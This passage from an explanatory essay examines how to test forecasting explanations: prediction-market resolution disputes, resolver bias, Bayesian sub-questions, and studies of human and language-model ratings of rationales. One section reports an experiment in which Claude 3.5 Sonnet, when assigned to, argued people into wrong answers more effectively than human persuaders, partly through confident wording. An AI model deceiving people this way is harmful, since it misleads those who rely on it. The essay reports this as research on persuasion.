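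An event may happen before a question's deadline but become public after it. On 1 June 2026 the company Strategy disclosed that it had sold bitcoin during the previous week. Polymarket had a contract on whether it would sell any by 31 May. The platform then explained that news of the sale also had to come out by the end of 31 May. Mint's *How a student’s surefire bet on Polymarket went to zero* reports that 1,838 accounts had bet $3.8 million on a sale. Experienced traders defended the ruling, because Polymarket had refused late information before and a bet might otherwise never be settled. Both readings of the deadline are sensible, so the rule should have been explicit from the start.

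Finally, the source may revise its figures. Statistical offices publish a first estimate of economic growth and update it later, so the answer to a question about growth above 2% can be "yes" in April and "no" in May. The criteria have to specify which release counts.

Careful drafting prevents only some of these failures. Wen and colleagues gave four language models the rules and dates of 1,098 Polymarket questions, half of which had led to disputes, and asked them to predict which ones had. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers conclude that disputes come mainly from developments outside the text, such as conflicting reports and slow official confirmation. The models may instead have been bad at spotting loopholes, but organisers should still expect some disputes over carefully written questions.

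### Whether Cardi B performed

Two prediction markets settled the same event differently after the 2026 Super Bowl. The rapper Cardi B danced on a porch set with other celebrities during Bad Bunny's halftime show, but it was unclear whether she was singing. Traders had wagered on who would perform, staking more than $47.3 million at Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, and more than $10 million at Polymarket. Cohen (2026), in *Prop bet chaos as Kalshi calls Cardi B’s Super Bowl cameo*, reports that Polymarket's contract resolved as "yes", which users disputed. Kalshi named no winner and paid out at the last price before it had paused trading, 26 cents for each "yes" contract and 74 cents for each "no".

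Kalshi told CBS News that its rules were clear, since singing and dancing counted as a performance and just dancing in the background did not. But Cardi B had been mouthing the words, which made the rules hard to apply. One trader complained to the federal regulator that he had received $1,300 instead of $5,000, according to CBS News' *Dispute over Cardi B's Super Bowl cameo roils prediction markets* (2026).

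Splitting the money may be a reasonable way to treat traders, but it would ruin a test of explanations. The last price, 0.26, was the crowd's forecast, so an organiser who entered it as the outcome would be scoring other forecasts by how close they came to the crowd's. A writer who had copied the price would get a perfect Brier score of zero, instead of the 0.07 he would have scored if the answer was "no" or the 0.55 if it was "yes".

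### The resolver's expectations

Kalshi's settlement is an unusually clear example of a common problem. When a question's wording doesn't determine the answer, someone with expectations of their own has to decide. A resolver who has just read a brilliant explanation of why the truce will collapse may count the skirmish of 12 April as the collapse, but she may treat it as an accident if most people expected the truce to hold. Even though the organiser has kept the outcome from the writer and the readers, their expectations can still influence the result through the resolver.

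On Polymarket, resolvers may also have money at stake. Anyone who proposes an answer posts a bond, and others have a set time to challenge the answer. Disputes can go to a vote among holders of a digital token called UMA, and those with more tokens get more weight. The Wall Street Journal analysed a year of these votes, in an article republished by Mint, and found that at least 60% of active voters had links to Polymarket accounts. In more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the answer.

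A stake does not prove that a vote was dishonest, and a spokesman for the foundation behind UMA said it had seen no credible evidence of manipulation. One voter who bet on disputes argued that people without a stake spent "five minutes max" on research. But UMA also fines those who vote with the minority, which gives even voters without a stake a reason to consider how others will vote as well as what happened.

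Expert judges do not solve the problem in specialised fields. Rogers (2022), in *A self-governing, self-regulating system for assessing scientific predictive power*, points out that often only a small group of specialists can judge a technical prediction, and they have biases of their own. Scientists may refuse to take part if their competitors will be the judges.

A few biased resolutions can greatly reduce a forecaster's measured advantage over the crowd. The analyst who disagreed with the crowd on 18 of 100 questions was right on 14 of those 18. If three of the 14 turn out to be ambiguous and the resolver settles all three the way the crowd expected, she is right on only 11 of the 18, or 61%. Her average crowd-relative score falls by almost half, from 0.073 to 0.038, while the mirroring writer's score stays at zero.

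Changing the rules partway through causes similar trouble. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,549 clarifications by market creators in Polymarket's records, most of them issued after the formal request for an answer had been made. Kalshi does this too, as in its market on who would "officially lead" Venezuela on 1 June 2026. Most traders favoured the interim president, Delcy Rodríguez. In April Kalshi announced that Maduro would win if the contract expired that day, although he was in jail in New York, because Venezuelan institutions still recognised him as the constitutional president. Mint reports that a trader who thought the market mispriced had pointed out the ambiguity to Kalshi a month earlier. Readers who had rated explanations of Rodríguez's prospects in February would, in effect, have been rating answers to a different question.

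### How often questions go wrong

Formal disputes are rare. Nechepurenko found 1,604 among 184,148 requests for an answer, or about 0.9%. This rate is a poor measure of how many answers are wrong, because people challenge a result only if they notice a mistake and have a reason to care.

Software from Bosse and colleagues at FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting systems, uses language models both to write questions and to settle them. Starting from 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles, web-searching agents drafted 14,073 questions about future events. (Some other systems write questions from news of events that have already happened.) Other agents then checked each draft for quality, ambiguity and whether a machine could settle it. After the drafts were filtered and duplicates removed, 1,499 questions remained, all due to resolve by the end of 2025.

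An expert forecaster then settled a random 100 of them by hand, taking 13 minutes per question on average, and found that three needed voiding. The software had answered two questions wrongly and failed to void two others. Allowing for the small sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of the questions were flawed enough to need voiding and that the software settled 4.9% wrongly. They compare the 3.9% with a historical rate of about 8% at Metaculus, a forecasting platform with human-written questions, but the margin of error on their estimate runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, so the two rates could be the same. Other experts who read 149 of the questions in advance rejected 12 (8%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

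Recording outcomes incorrectly hurts the scores of confident forecasters most. If a forecaster always states 90% and is right 90% of the time, her average Brier score should be 0.09. If 2% of the outcomes are recorded the wrong way round, it worsens to 0.103. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25 with or without the errors. Random recording errors therefore make good forecasters look more like poor ones.

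Mistakes that favour the expected answer would be worse, and machine resolvers could make them because they tend to answer "no" when a web search finds no report of an event. Many questions can resolve as "no" only if someone establishes that nothing happened. One such question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. Additions to such lists often go unreported, so a search can miss them. The agents, which ran on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, got this question wrong. The two wrong answers in the checked sample were in opposite directions, but two cases are too few to rule out an overall bias.

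### Limiting the resolver's discretion

The simplest protection is to give the resolver the question, the criteria and the evidence about what happened, but to withhold the explanations, their ratings and the crowd forecast. She may still learn from a news archive what people expected, but not which writer would benefit from her decision.

Language models make blind resolvers easy to obtain. Wen and colleagues asked five models to settle 259 disputed Polymarket questions using only information from before the final ruling. The best model agreed with 89.58% of the token holders' rulings. A model with no bet on the result can therefore mostly reproduce those rulings, though this does not show that the rulings were right.

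Resolvers should also work separately. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, had three small or older models settle 1,189 Kalshi questions from the same search results. A confidence-weighted vote was 83.43% accurate, compared with 82.42% for the best single model. When the models could see one another's answers and revise their own, accuracy fell to about 76%, below that of every model working alone. Kota attributes the drop to confident but wrong answers that led other models to abandon correct ones. Stronger models might be less susceptible to this, but working separately also helps identify doubtful cases, because the models disagree on them. All three models agreed with high confidence on 47% of the questions, and they were right on 97.87% of those. Kota proposes sending the remaining questions to people.

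The rules for voiding questions need to be set before the outcome is known. An organiser who can void questions afterwards can remove the ones her favourite writer got wrong, perhaps without realising it. Even a fixed rule is not quite neutral, because a government shutdown may void questions about the economy in the same months when the economy surprises people. The list of voided questions is therefore worth publishing, with the crowd's forecast for each.

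For questions that remain ambiguous, the organiser can report the results under both readings. The crowd-relative score makes this fairly painless. If a forecaster stated $f$ and the crowd stated $q$, changing the answer from "no" to "yes" changes her score on that question by

$$\left[(q-1)^2-(f-1)^2\right]-\left[q^2-f^2\right] = 2(f-q)$$

How the question is read doesn't affect the score of a forecaster who agreed with the crowd. But a forecaster who gave Cardi B a 60% chance of performing, when the crowd gave 26%, would score 0.39 if the answer was "yes" and −0.29 if it was "no". If the ranking of writers depends on how a few such questions are read, the test has not established which writers are better.

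### Right for the wrong reason

Even when a question can be settled clearly, its outcome tests the forecast rather than the explanation. On 20 December 2013, a forecaster in the geopolitical tournament gave the six-party talks a 2% chance of resuming before the new year, under the condition about wartime command. The forecaster's rationale, reported by Karvetski and colleagues, gave three reasons: time was running out, the United States kept making nuclear weapons part of the discussion, and Kim Jong Un had not signalled that he was willing to discuss them.

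The talks did not resume, so a 2% forecast earns a Brier score of 0.0004, which is nearly perfect. But anyone who noticed that only eleven days were left could have said 2% without knowing anything about Kim, so the outcome gives almost no information about whether the two diplomatic reasons were correct.

Bayes' rule, which says how far evidence should shift belief between rival hypotheses, shows how weak this kind of evidence can be. Suppose two writers both expect a central bank to cut its interest rate next month. According to explanation $A$, the bank will cut because inflation is falling. According to explanation $B$, it will cut because unemployment is rising, even though inflation is not falling much. If $A$ is right, a cut has a probability of 0.9, and if $B$ is right, 0.8. After the bank cuts, the odds between them are

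$$\frac{\Pr(A \mid \text{cut})}{\Pr(B \mid \text{cut})} = \frac{0.9}{0.8} \times \frac{\Pr(A)}{\Pr(B)}$$

The cut favours $A$ by 1.125 to 1. A reader who thought the two explanations equally likely should now give $A$ a probability of about 53%. Both writers forecast the cut correctly, but the reader has learned very little about which of them understood the bank.

A sub-question is a smaller question about something on which the explanations disagree, such as whether the next inflation figure will be lower than the last one. The probability of a lower figure is 0.8 if $A$ is right and 0.3 if $B$ is right, so a lower figure would favour $A$ by $0.8/0.3$, or about 2.67 to 1. It would take nine separate cuts, each favouring $A$ by 1.125 to 1, to provide at least as much evidence.

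If the cut and the inflation figure are independent given each explanation, their ratios multiply to $1.125 \times 2.67 = 3$. A reader who gave $A$ a 50% chance should now give it 75%. If the bank cuts but inflation doesn't fall, the combined evidence favours $B$ by $(0.8 \times 0.7)/(0.9 \times 0.2)$, or 3.1 to 1, so the writer of $A$ predicted the cut correctly but probably gave the wrong reason for it.

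The independence assumption is doubtful here because, under explanation $A$, lower inflation leads to the cut. Suppose that a lower figure would guarantee a cut under either explanation. The probability of seeing both the lower figure and the cut is then 0.8 under $A$ and 0.3 under $B$. The ratio is 2.67, the same as for the inflation figure alone, so the cut adds no further evidence once the figure is known. Organisers who multiply the ratios from several related sub-questions can easily count the same evidence twice.

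### Questions that test the reasons

A sub-question is useful only if the explanation depends on its answer and the rival explanation gives that answer a different probability. The writer must also commit to the sub-question before anyone knows the answer. Each side should supply its own probabilities, because the writer of $A$ has an incentive to claim that $B$ makes falling inflation unlikely. A sub-question can be as predictable as the main one, so the organiser also needs a crowd forecast for it. Otherwise a mirroring writer could easily score points by listing ten things that everyone expects.

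Some evidence suggests that sub-questions improve forecasts. Bosse and colleagues took 500 of their machine-written questions and had an agent write three to five sub-questions for each. One model researched and forecast the sub-questions, and another used the results to answer the main question. The average Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132, and the version with sub-questions scored better in 94.4% of repeated resamples of the questions. The agents also did more research for that version, and did it two days later than the rest, so the sub-questions may explain only part of the gain. The experiment did not measure whether sub-questions help anyone tell a good explanation from a lucky one.

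An explanation can also pass its sub-questions by accident. Inflation might fall, but the bank might cut its rate to rescue a failing lender. Explanation $A$ would then pass both tests and still be wrong. A question about the bank's published reasons would help, though only partly, because central banks word those reasons carefully.

Conditional questions, about what will happen if something else happens first, get closer to a claim about causes. Suppose a writer claims that monitors from the neighbouring state will save the ceasefire. An organiser can ask her how likely the ceasefire is to hold if monitors reach the border crossing by 1 April, and how likely it is to hold if they do not. She might answer 85% and 50% if she believes in the monitors, but if she answers 80% both times, they were not really part of her reasoning.

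Only one of the two questions can resolve, and the organiser has to void the other. Half the questions in such pairs are therefore lost, and a fair test already needs many. Conditional questions also cannot show whether the condition causes the outcome. The neighbouring state might send monitors only where it already expects peace, and truces with monitors would then last longer even if the monitors did nothing. The condition should also be one that the explanation relies on. The question about the six-party talks was conditional on an announcement about wartime command in South Korea, which the forecaster's three reasons did not mention, so even a surprising answer would have been little evidence for or against them.

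In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design the test together and agree beforehand on what each result would mean. Rogers imagines two research groups, one in Stockholm and one in Chicago, with rival models of American storms. They start with a vague question about whose model will better estimate the number of large storms in the 2020s. The Stockholm model allows for as many as 300 tornadoes in Kansas in 2024, while the Chicago model rules out that many. After some negotiation, the groups agree to ask whether Kansas will have at least 300 tornadoes that year.

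This is much easier to settle, but it may be a poor test of the two models. Suppose the Stockholm model gives 300 tornadoes a 10% chance and the Chicago model gives them 0.1%. A "yes" would favour Stockholm by 100 to 1, but a "no" would favour Chicago by only $0.999/0.9$, or 1.11 to 1. Since "no" is the likely answer under both models, the result would probably teach the two groups almost nothing. They would do better to choose a lower number of tornadoes, one that is likely under the Stockholm model and unlikely under the Chicago model.

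The Cogitate Consortium, a group of neuroscience laboratories, published the results of an adversarial collaboration in 2025. It tested two theories of consciousness by recording people's brain activity while they looked at images. Both theories accept that people see the images, so their supporters agreed in advance on predictions about where and when the brain activity would occur. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronised while an image was visible, but the recordings did not show this. Global neuronal workspace theory predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when the image disappeared, which was mostly missing. Some other predictions of each theory held up.

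The ratio between two explanations' probabilities would hide a result like this one. If the observed event had a probability of 0.02 under one explanation and 0.01 under the other, the first is ahead by 2 to 1, but a third explanation that made the event likely would beat both. Organisers should therefore publish the probability of the actual result under each explanation as well as the ratio.

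## How well readers' advance ratings matched what happened

From 2011 to 2015, a US intelligence research agency sponsored a geopolitical forecasting tournament called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE). Readers rated thousands of the tournament's explanations before the outcomes were known. Karvetski and colleagues found that a reader's rating of a single explanation was almost unrelated to the accuracy of the accompanying forecast. In a newer set of ratings, on questions that resolved in 2025, the relationship was stronger but still weak.

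### What the raters did

In ACE's last season, the organisers showed rationales from the main forecasting site as "tips" to forecasters on a parallel site who had already made forecasts on the same questions. These readers saw each rationale without its author's probability, rated its usefulness from 1 to 5, and could then revise their own forecasts.

The scale was based on a checklist called CHAMPS KNOW, which the tournament team also used to train forecasters. The checklist covers habits such as looking for comparison classes (similar past cases), adjusting forecasts as evidence changes, and considering unlikely events that would upset the forecast. Raters were supposed to give a 1 to a rationale that used none of the checklist and a 5 to one that integrated it extremely well.

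Karvetski and colleagues limited their analysis to yes-or-no questions and to rationales with at least ten words and three ratings. That left 58,104 ratings of 5,190 rationales on 87 questions, or about 11 ratings per rationale. They averaged each rationale's ratings and compared the average with the crowd-relative score of the attached forecast.

The correlation was 0.07. If ratings and accuracy both followed bell curves, the chance that the better-rated of two random rationales came with the more accurate forecast would be

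$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

which is about 52% when $r$ is 0.07. Choosing by rating is therefore only slightly better than tossing a coin.

Luck affects the score of every forecast, so no method can get close to a correlation of 1. It is fairer to compare the ratings with the forecaster's own record. Across three pairs of ACE seasons, a forecaster's accuracy in one season correlated at only 0.13 with the accuracy of individual forecasts in the next. The ratings were about half as informative as this record.

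The ratings were mainly useful for identifying bad rationales, and even there they were only a weak guide. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the rationales into nine equal groups by average rating. The crowd-relative score rose from −0.10 in the lowest group to −0.05 in the third lowest, but it barely changed within the middle three groups or within the top three, so a top rating was little more informative than a fairly good one.

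Ratings were more informative about forecasters than about individual explanations. Among 141 forecasters with at least ten rated rationales, the average rating had a correlation of 0.40 with accuracy over the season. Averaging removes much of the luck from both numbers. People who keep their forecasts up to date also get better season scores, so the score partly measures diligence, and diligent people may write explanations that readers like. Across the wider tournament, people who wrote longer rationales were somewhat more accurate over a season (a correlation of 0.24), but the length of a single rationale was unrelated to the accuracy of its forecast.

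### What the raters rewarded

Readers tended to rate longer explanations higher. The square root of the word count correlated with ratings at 0.62 but with accuracy at −0.03. (On this scale, going from 25 words to 100 counts as much as going from 100 to 225.) The checklist probably encouraged this preference, since covering more of it takes more words.

Readers also liked checkable facts, which did tend to accompany better forecasts. Their more serious mistake was barely penalising extreme confidence, meaning flat statements that something will or will not happen. When Karvetski and colleagues used length and 50 features of the reasoning to predict accuracy, extreme confidence had the largest weight, and it was negative. When they used the same features to predict ratings, its weight was close to zero.

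An organiser could correct for length with the partial correlation used earlier for audience expectation. With length in the place of expectation, the correlation between ratings and accuracy becomes

$$\frac{0.07 - (0.62)(-0.03)}{\sqrt{(1-0.62^2)(1-(-0.03)^2)}} \approx 0.11$$

This is still low, but it is a large improvement for a correction that takes so little work. Asking all writers for explanations of about the same length might have a similar effect.

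The raters often disagreed. Among pairs who rated at least 100 of the same rationales, the average kappa was 0.24, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The average correlation between two raters was 0.33.

It is tempting to blame this disagreement for the poor result, but averaging had already removed most of it. If two raters correlate at $r$, the reliability of an average of $k$ ratings is

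$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

With 11 ratings per rationale and $r = 0.33$, the reliability of the average rating is 0.84. Perfectly reliable ratings would have correlated with accuracy at $0.07/\sqrt{0.84}$, or about 0.08. Even if every rationale had received only three ratings, the corrected figure would be 0.09. The readers' average opinion was fairly stable, so recruiting more readers would hardly have raised the correlation.

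### Looking for accuracy in the text

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues), used simple software to look for comparison classes in rationales as a possible sign of accuracy. One question in a 2019 tournament asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile by the end of September. One forecaster wrote about how Kim Jong Un behaves when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last such launch had been in 2017, which gives some idea of how often launches happen. The researchers trained a program to recognise rationales like the second from words such as "last", "average" and "between".

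Among 485 forecasters in the 2019 tournament, accuracy correlated at 0.18 with use of comparison classes, 0.20 with weighing opposing considerations, and 0.12 with word count. The measure of opposing considerations in practice reflects how often people wrote words like "however". In ACE, the correlations were 0.32 for comparison classes and 0.28 for opposing considerations. Forecasters could also tick a box to say they had used a comparison class, but their ticks correlated with accuracy at 0.15, compared with 0.33 for the program's ratings.

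In the same study, some ACE forecasters knew that the organisers would judge them by how well their rationales followed the checklist, not by their accuracy. In a regression that controlled for training and teamwork, being judged this way added about 21 words to a rationale but only 0.04 standard deviations to accuracy. Working in a team added about 9 words to a rationale and 0.18 standard deviations to accuracy.

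All of these correlations with accuracy are for forecasters, averaged over many questions. The older methods barely predicted the accuracy of single forecasts. When Karvetski and colleagues combined 122 such measures in their 2026 paper, the result had a correlation of 0.06 with accuracy.

### Sixty markers scored by a language model

Karvetski and colleagues then tried a language model, which can recognise a line of reasoning without relying on particular words. They wrote short definitions of 60 features of reasoning, which they call Explanation Quality Markers, and predicted whether each would go with better forecasts, worse forecasts or neither. They expected "statistical reasoning", using past cases or data, to go with better forecasts, and "simplification bias", reducing a complex situation to a simplistic view, to go with worse ones.

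GPT-4o read each rationale along with the question, its resolution criteria and the forecast. It scored each marker 0 for no evidence, 1 for partial or mixed evidence, or 2 for clear evidence. It scored all 60 markers in one reply per rationale, and the full set of 55,463 rationales cost about $400. The researchers dropped ten markers that appeared in fewer than 1% of rationales.

To combine the other 50 scores into a single number, they used a form of regression called LASSO, which gives each marker a weight and sets the weights of unhelpful markers to zero. In its standard form it chooses the weights $b_j$ that minimise

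$$\sum_i \Big(y_i - b_0 - \sum_j b_j x_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |b_j|$$

Here $y_i$ is the crowd-relative score of forecast $i$, and $x_{ij}$ is the score of its rationale on marker $j$. The first part favors weights that predict accuracy well. The second penalizes every nonzero weight, and a larger $\lambda$ increases the penalty, so fewer markers keep a nonzero weight. For the comparison with human raters, Karvetski and colleagues fitted the weights to 28,542 rationales from the first three seasons and applied them to the fourth, so the rated rationales had no influence on the weights.

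On the 5,190 rated rationales, the combined score had a correlation of 0.23 with accuracy, more than three times the correlation for human ratings. By the bell-curve formula, the higher-scoring of two rationales would have the more accurate forecast about 57% of the time. The markers were also best at finding bad forecasts. The crowd-relative score rose from −0.18 in the lowest of the nine groups to −0.05 in the third lowest, and only slightly after that.

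Across all 55,463 rationales the correlation was 0.19, and 19 of the 50 markers kept a nonzero weight. Agreement between the rationale and the forecast had the largest positive weight, and extreme confidence had the largest negative one. Oddly, calling an outcome inevitable or impossible had a positive weight, perhaps because many tournament questions were about dramatic changes that were close to impossible. Causal reasoning, which is what people usually mean by explaining, appeared in 77% of rationales, compared with 19% for statistical reasoning. But causal reasoning had a slightly negative weight, so it did not go with better forecasts once the other markers were taken into account.

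The combined score is a poor way to find the best explanation in a good group. Karvetski and colleagues took 30 early forecasts on each question and kept the 10 or 20 with the highest scores. The median of these was hardly more accurate than the median of all 30, because most of the outliers that the markers detect already have little effect on a median.

### An unequal contest

The language model did better than the human raters, but it had several advantages, including access to the forecasts, which the raters didn't see. The marker with the largest positive weight was whether a rationale agreed with its probability, which no one can judge without seeing the probability. A scorer who sees a 90% forecast that a stable government will fall this month can also guess that the forecast is bad without reading the reasons. Karvetski and colleagues tested six variations of the prompt, but all of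 them included the forecast, so it is unclear how much of the 0.23 came from the explanations. A fairer comparison would hide the probability from the model or show it to the human raters.

GPT-4o's training data may also have included the answers. The ACE questions had resolved by 2015, and OpenAI gives October 2023 as the model's training cutoff. Fischhoff's students judged facts more relevant when they fitted the ending they had been told, and GPT-4o could similarly have rated rationales as more biased when they turned out wrong. Its scores for ACE were therefore not advance ratings, even though the rationales were written before the outcomes were known.

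The regression had also been fitted to the outcomes of thousands of earlier forecasts. The organisers had asked the raters to judge how useful a rationale was and how well it followed a checklist, not to predict accuracy. The 0.07 therefore shows how well that kind of rating matched accuracy in ACE. People asked to pick out accurate forecasts, and given regular feedback, might do better.

GPT-4o's scores also depended on whether it scored the markers separately or together. When it scored one marker at a time on a sample of 500 rationales, it reported clear evidence in 497 of them that the forecast and the rationale did not match. It had reported this far less often when it scored all the markers together. Karvetski and colleagues suggest that having related definitions side by side helps the model distinguish between them.

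These findings are correlations, so teaching people to write rationales with better markers may not improve their forecasts. ACE had randomly assigned some forecasters to a course on probability. Among newcomers in the last three seasons, the 214 who took it scored higher than the 199 who did not on statistical reasoning, use of facts and three other markers that the researchers expected to correlate with accuracy. But the two groups were almost equally accurate over the season, at −0.12 and −0.13 on a scale where 0 is average. Earlier work on ACE had found that the training helped, and results from the first of these three seasons tended in the same direction, so it remains unclear whether the course improves accuracy. Either way, writers who knew how a test scored the markers could probably raise their scores without forecasting any better.

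### Ratings from 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a newer experiment, Team Dynamics, to study how team discussion affects forecasts. Participants first made forecasts and wrote rationales alone. Later they rated other people's rationales from 1 to 5 for how much they helped them update their own forecasts. The 24 questions resolved in summer 2025, long after GPT-4o's stated cutoff, which removes the worry that the model knew the answers. In total, 42,809 rationales had at least ten words and three ratings.

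These questions asked for numbers. Each forecaster gave a low, a middle and a high value, which the result should fall below with a chance of 25%, 50% and 75%. If a forecaster states the value $q$ for the chance $\alpha$ and the result is $x$, the penalty is

$$\alpha \max(x-q,\,0) + (1-\alpha)\max(q-x,\,0)$$

Suppose a forecaster gives $80 as the high value for a price, so $\alpha$ is 0.75. If the price is $90, the penalty is $0.75 \times 10 = 7.5$. If it is $70, the penalty is $0.25 \times 10 = 2.5$, which is smaller because she thought the price was more likely to be below $80 than above it. Karvetski and colleagues averaged each forecaster's three penalties and ranked the forecasters on each question.

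They scored the rationales with GPT-4o as before and kept the weights they had fitted to ACE.

| | ACE, human ratings | ACE, markers | Team Dynamics, human ratings | Team Dynamics, markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single forecasts | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Forecasters | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.46 |

For single forecasts, people now did slightly better than the model. The correlations, 0.19 for people and 0.16 for the model, correspond to picking the more accurate of two forecasts about 56% and 55% of the time. The rationales covered only 24 questions, so a different set of questions could easily reverse the order. The markers were still clearly better at predicting which forecasters would be accurate, whereas in ACE their lead on this was not statistically significant.

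The markers' 0.16 is close to their 0.19 across all of ACE, so knowledge of past outcomes probably explains little of their success. The reason the human ratings improved so much is less clear. Asking whether a rationale would help the reader's own forecast may be a better question than asking how well it follows a checklist. Even without the checklist to encourage length, readers still tended to rate longer rationales higher, with a correlation of 0.53.

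The new measure of accuracy may also have helped. It ranks forecasters against one another without subtracting a crowd forecast. Forecasters who stay near the middle of the crowd will usually rank above those who stray far from it, so readers who simply liked conventional answers would appear to have good judgment.

### The raters' own forecasts

Comparing each rating with the rater's own forecast would test for this problem directly. ACE collected the necessary data, but Karvetski and colleagues report no such analysis for ACE or for Team Dynamics. It is therefore unclear, for either set of ratings, how much readers were responding to the explanation and how much to their agreement with its conclusion.

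The test would not be difficult. Suppose twelve people rate a rationale for why the six-party talks will resume, and six of them had already put the chance of that above 50%. All twelve are judging the same argument, so if those six rate it higher than the other six do, and the pattern holds across hundreds of rationales, readers' expectations are affecting the ratings. The researchers could then estimate the size of the effect, subtract it from each rating, and check whether the adjusted ratings still predict accuracy. Because some raters are harsher than others, the researchers would also need to compare each rating with that person's usual one.

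The crowd-relative score used for ACE removes only part of the problem. The rated rationales had an average score of −0.06, so a writer who copied the crowd, and therefore scored 0, did better than average. Suppose half the writers copy the crowd and score 0, while the other half depart from it and average −0.12. Readers who care only about agreement with the crowd will rate the first half higher, and their ratings will correlate with accuracy even though they ignored every argument.

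Still, the correlation in ACE was only 0.07, so if skill and agreement both push it up, neither can have added much. The checklist may have drawn readers' attention away from the conclusion, and hiding the probability may have helped as well. The correlation in Team Dynamics was 0.19, so either skill or agreement could have added more there.

### Persuasion without an answer key

Besides collecting ratings, researchers can measure what readers think of an explanation by checking whether it changes their answers. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, recruited 1,242 people in the United States for an online quiz. Of these, 888 answered ten questions each, either alone or while chatting with a persuader. The persuader was one of the other 354 participants or the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question,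 the software assigned the persuader to steer the quiz taker towards the right answer or the wrong one. The best quiz takers and the best human persuaders earned bonuses.

Of the 54 questions in the pool, 18 concerned events two weeks away, such as whether New York would be warmer or the S&P 500 higher. Liu and colleagues ran the experiment on 10 February 2025 and looked up the answers on 24 February. Because these answers were not yet known during the experiment, the researchers told the persuaders the trend over the previous two weeks instead. If New York had become warmer since late January, they counted "warmer" as the right answer when measuring persuasion. They call steering towards the right answer truthful persuasion and steering away from it deceptive persuasion.

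The main measure was compliance, the share of answers that matched the side the persuader was supposed to argue for.

| Compliance | Claude, all questions | People, all questions | Claude, without coming events | People, without coming events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All persuasion | 67.5% | 59.9% | 67.2% | 59.3% |
| "Truthful" | 88.6% | 85.1% | 94.0% | 89.8% |
| "Deceptive" | 45.7% | 35.4% | 40.0% | 28.2% |

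Claude was more persuasive than people with or without the questions about coming events, but including those questions narrowed the gap between truthful and deceptive persuasion. They made up about a third of each quiz, so their separate rates can be estimated from the table. Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for about 78% of the time when it argued for the trend and 57% when it argued against it. For human persuaders, the figures were about 76% and 50%. These gaps of about 21 points for Claude and 26 for people compare with 54 and 62 points on the other questions. Knowing a fact, such as who was the first man on the moon, gives quiz takers some protection from a bad argument, and few people know much about what the temperature will be in two weeks.

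Because the recent trend stands in for the answer on these 18 questions, "truthful" means arguing for the trend and "deceptive" means arguing against it. The trend matched the outcome on 14 of the questions. On the other four, the labels were backwards, and the persuader called deceptive was defending what turned out to be true.

The trend gave the wrong answer on four of the 18 questions, which weakens the link between persuasion and accuracy. Suppose a persuader moves 10 more people per 100 to the trend's answer on each question. That adds 10 correct answers per 100 on 14 questions and removes 10 on the other four, so the average gain is $10 \times (14-4)/18$, or about 5.6. Liu and colleagues scored accuracy by the real outcomes, and their results fit this. Truthful persuasion by Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points compared with people who took the quiz alone, and by about 14 points when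 the questions about coming events were excluded. Deceptive persuasion lowered accuracy by 15.1 points with those questions and by about 19 without them.

Liu and colleagues instructed Claude to treat whichever outcome it thought most likely as the correct answer, but they measured compliance by the trend. If New York had been getting warmer and Claude expected a cold spell, it could follow its instructions by arguing for "colder", and a quiz taker it persuaded would count as not complying. To check whether this mismatch explained Claude's overall lead over people, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet reclassify the direction of persuasion. The lead grew from 7.6 points to 8.8, so the mismatch had not created it.

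Another drawback of using the trend to test explanations is that quiz takers are likely to expect it already, so an explanation that argues for it often mirrors their expectations. The answers of the 180 people who took the quiz alone measure what the audience expected on each question. Liu and colleagues used these answers to check whether Claude's advantage over people depended on how many quiz takers would have been right without help, and found no sign that it did. That check covered 42 questions of all three kinds and did not test whether people were easier to persuade of what they already expected about coming events.

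The chats also suggest why readers in ACE might have forgiven overconfidence. Claude used words such as "absolutely" and "completely" more than human persuaders, and people complied more with persuaders who used them often. Claude also wrote about five times as many words per chat, but length did not clearly predict compliance once the researchers accounted for word choice and tone. These analyses covered every kind of question. The researchers also did not randomize word choice, so some other quality that accompanied certainty may have persuaded people.

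### Language models as readers

Researchers can also test whether reading explanations improves language models' forecasts of events after their training cutoffs. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tried this with 202 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament for AI forecasters. They say all the models' training cutoffs came before the questions were published. The models worked in groups of three. Each made a forecast separately, then reviewed all three forecasts and their rationales and forecast again.

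The researchers scored each group's median forecast by log loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability given to what happened, so lower is better. For groups made up of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all given the same background information, log loss fell from 0.501 to 0.481. That is like raising the typical probability given to the true outcome from 60.6% to 61.8%.

The improvement had a p-value of 0.017. But Schneider and Schramm tested four conditions without adjusting for the number of tests, and the usual adjustment would require a p-value below 0.0125. When the different models each had different information, the improvement was about the same size, 0.022, but it varied too much between questions to be statistically significant.

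It is also unclear whether the explanations contributed to the improvement. The models saw one another's probabilities along with the explanations, and they could have improved the median just by moving towards the average of the three probabilities. A condition in which they saw only the probabilities would have shown what the explanations added.

Groups made up of three copies of the same model did not benefit. Their log loss rose by 0.008 when the copies had different information and by 0.020 when they had the same information, though neither change was statistically significant. Schneider and Schramm suggest that copies share biases, so reading one another's forecasts adds no new perspective.

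## Predictions registered before research results exist

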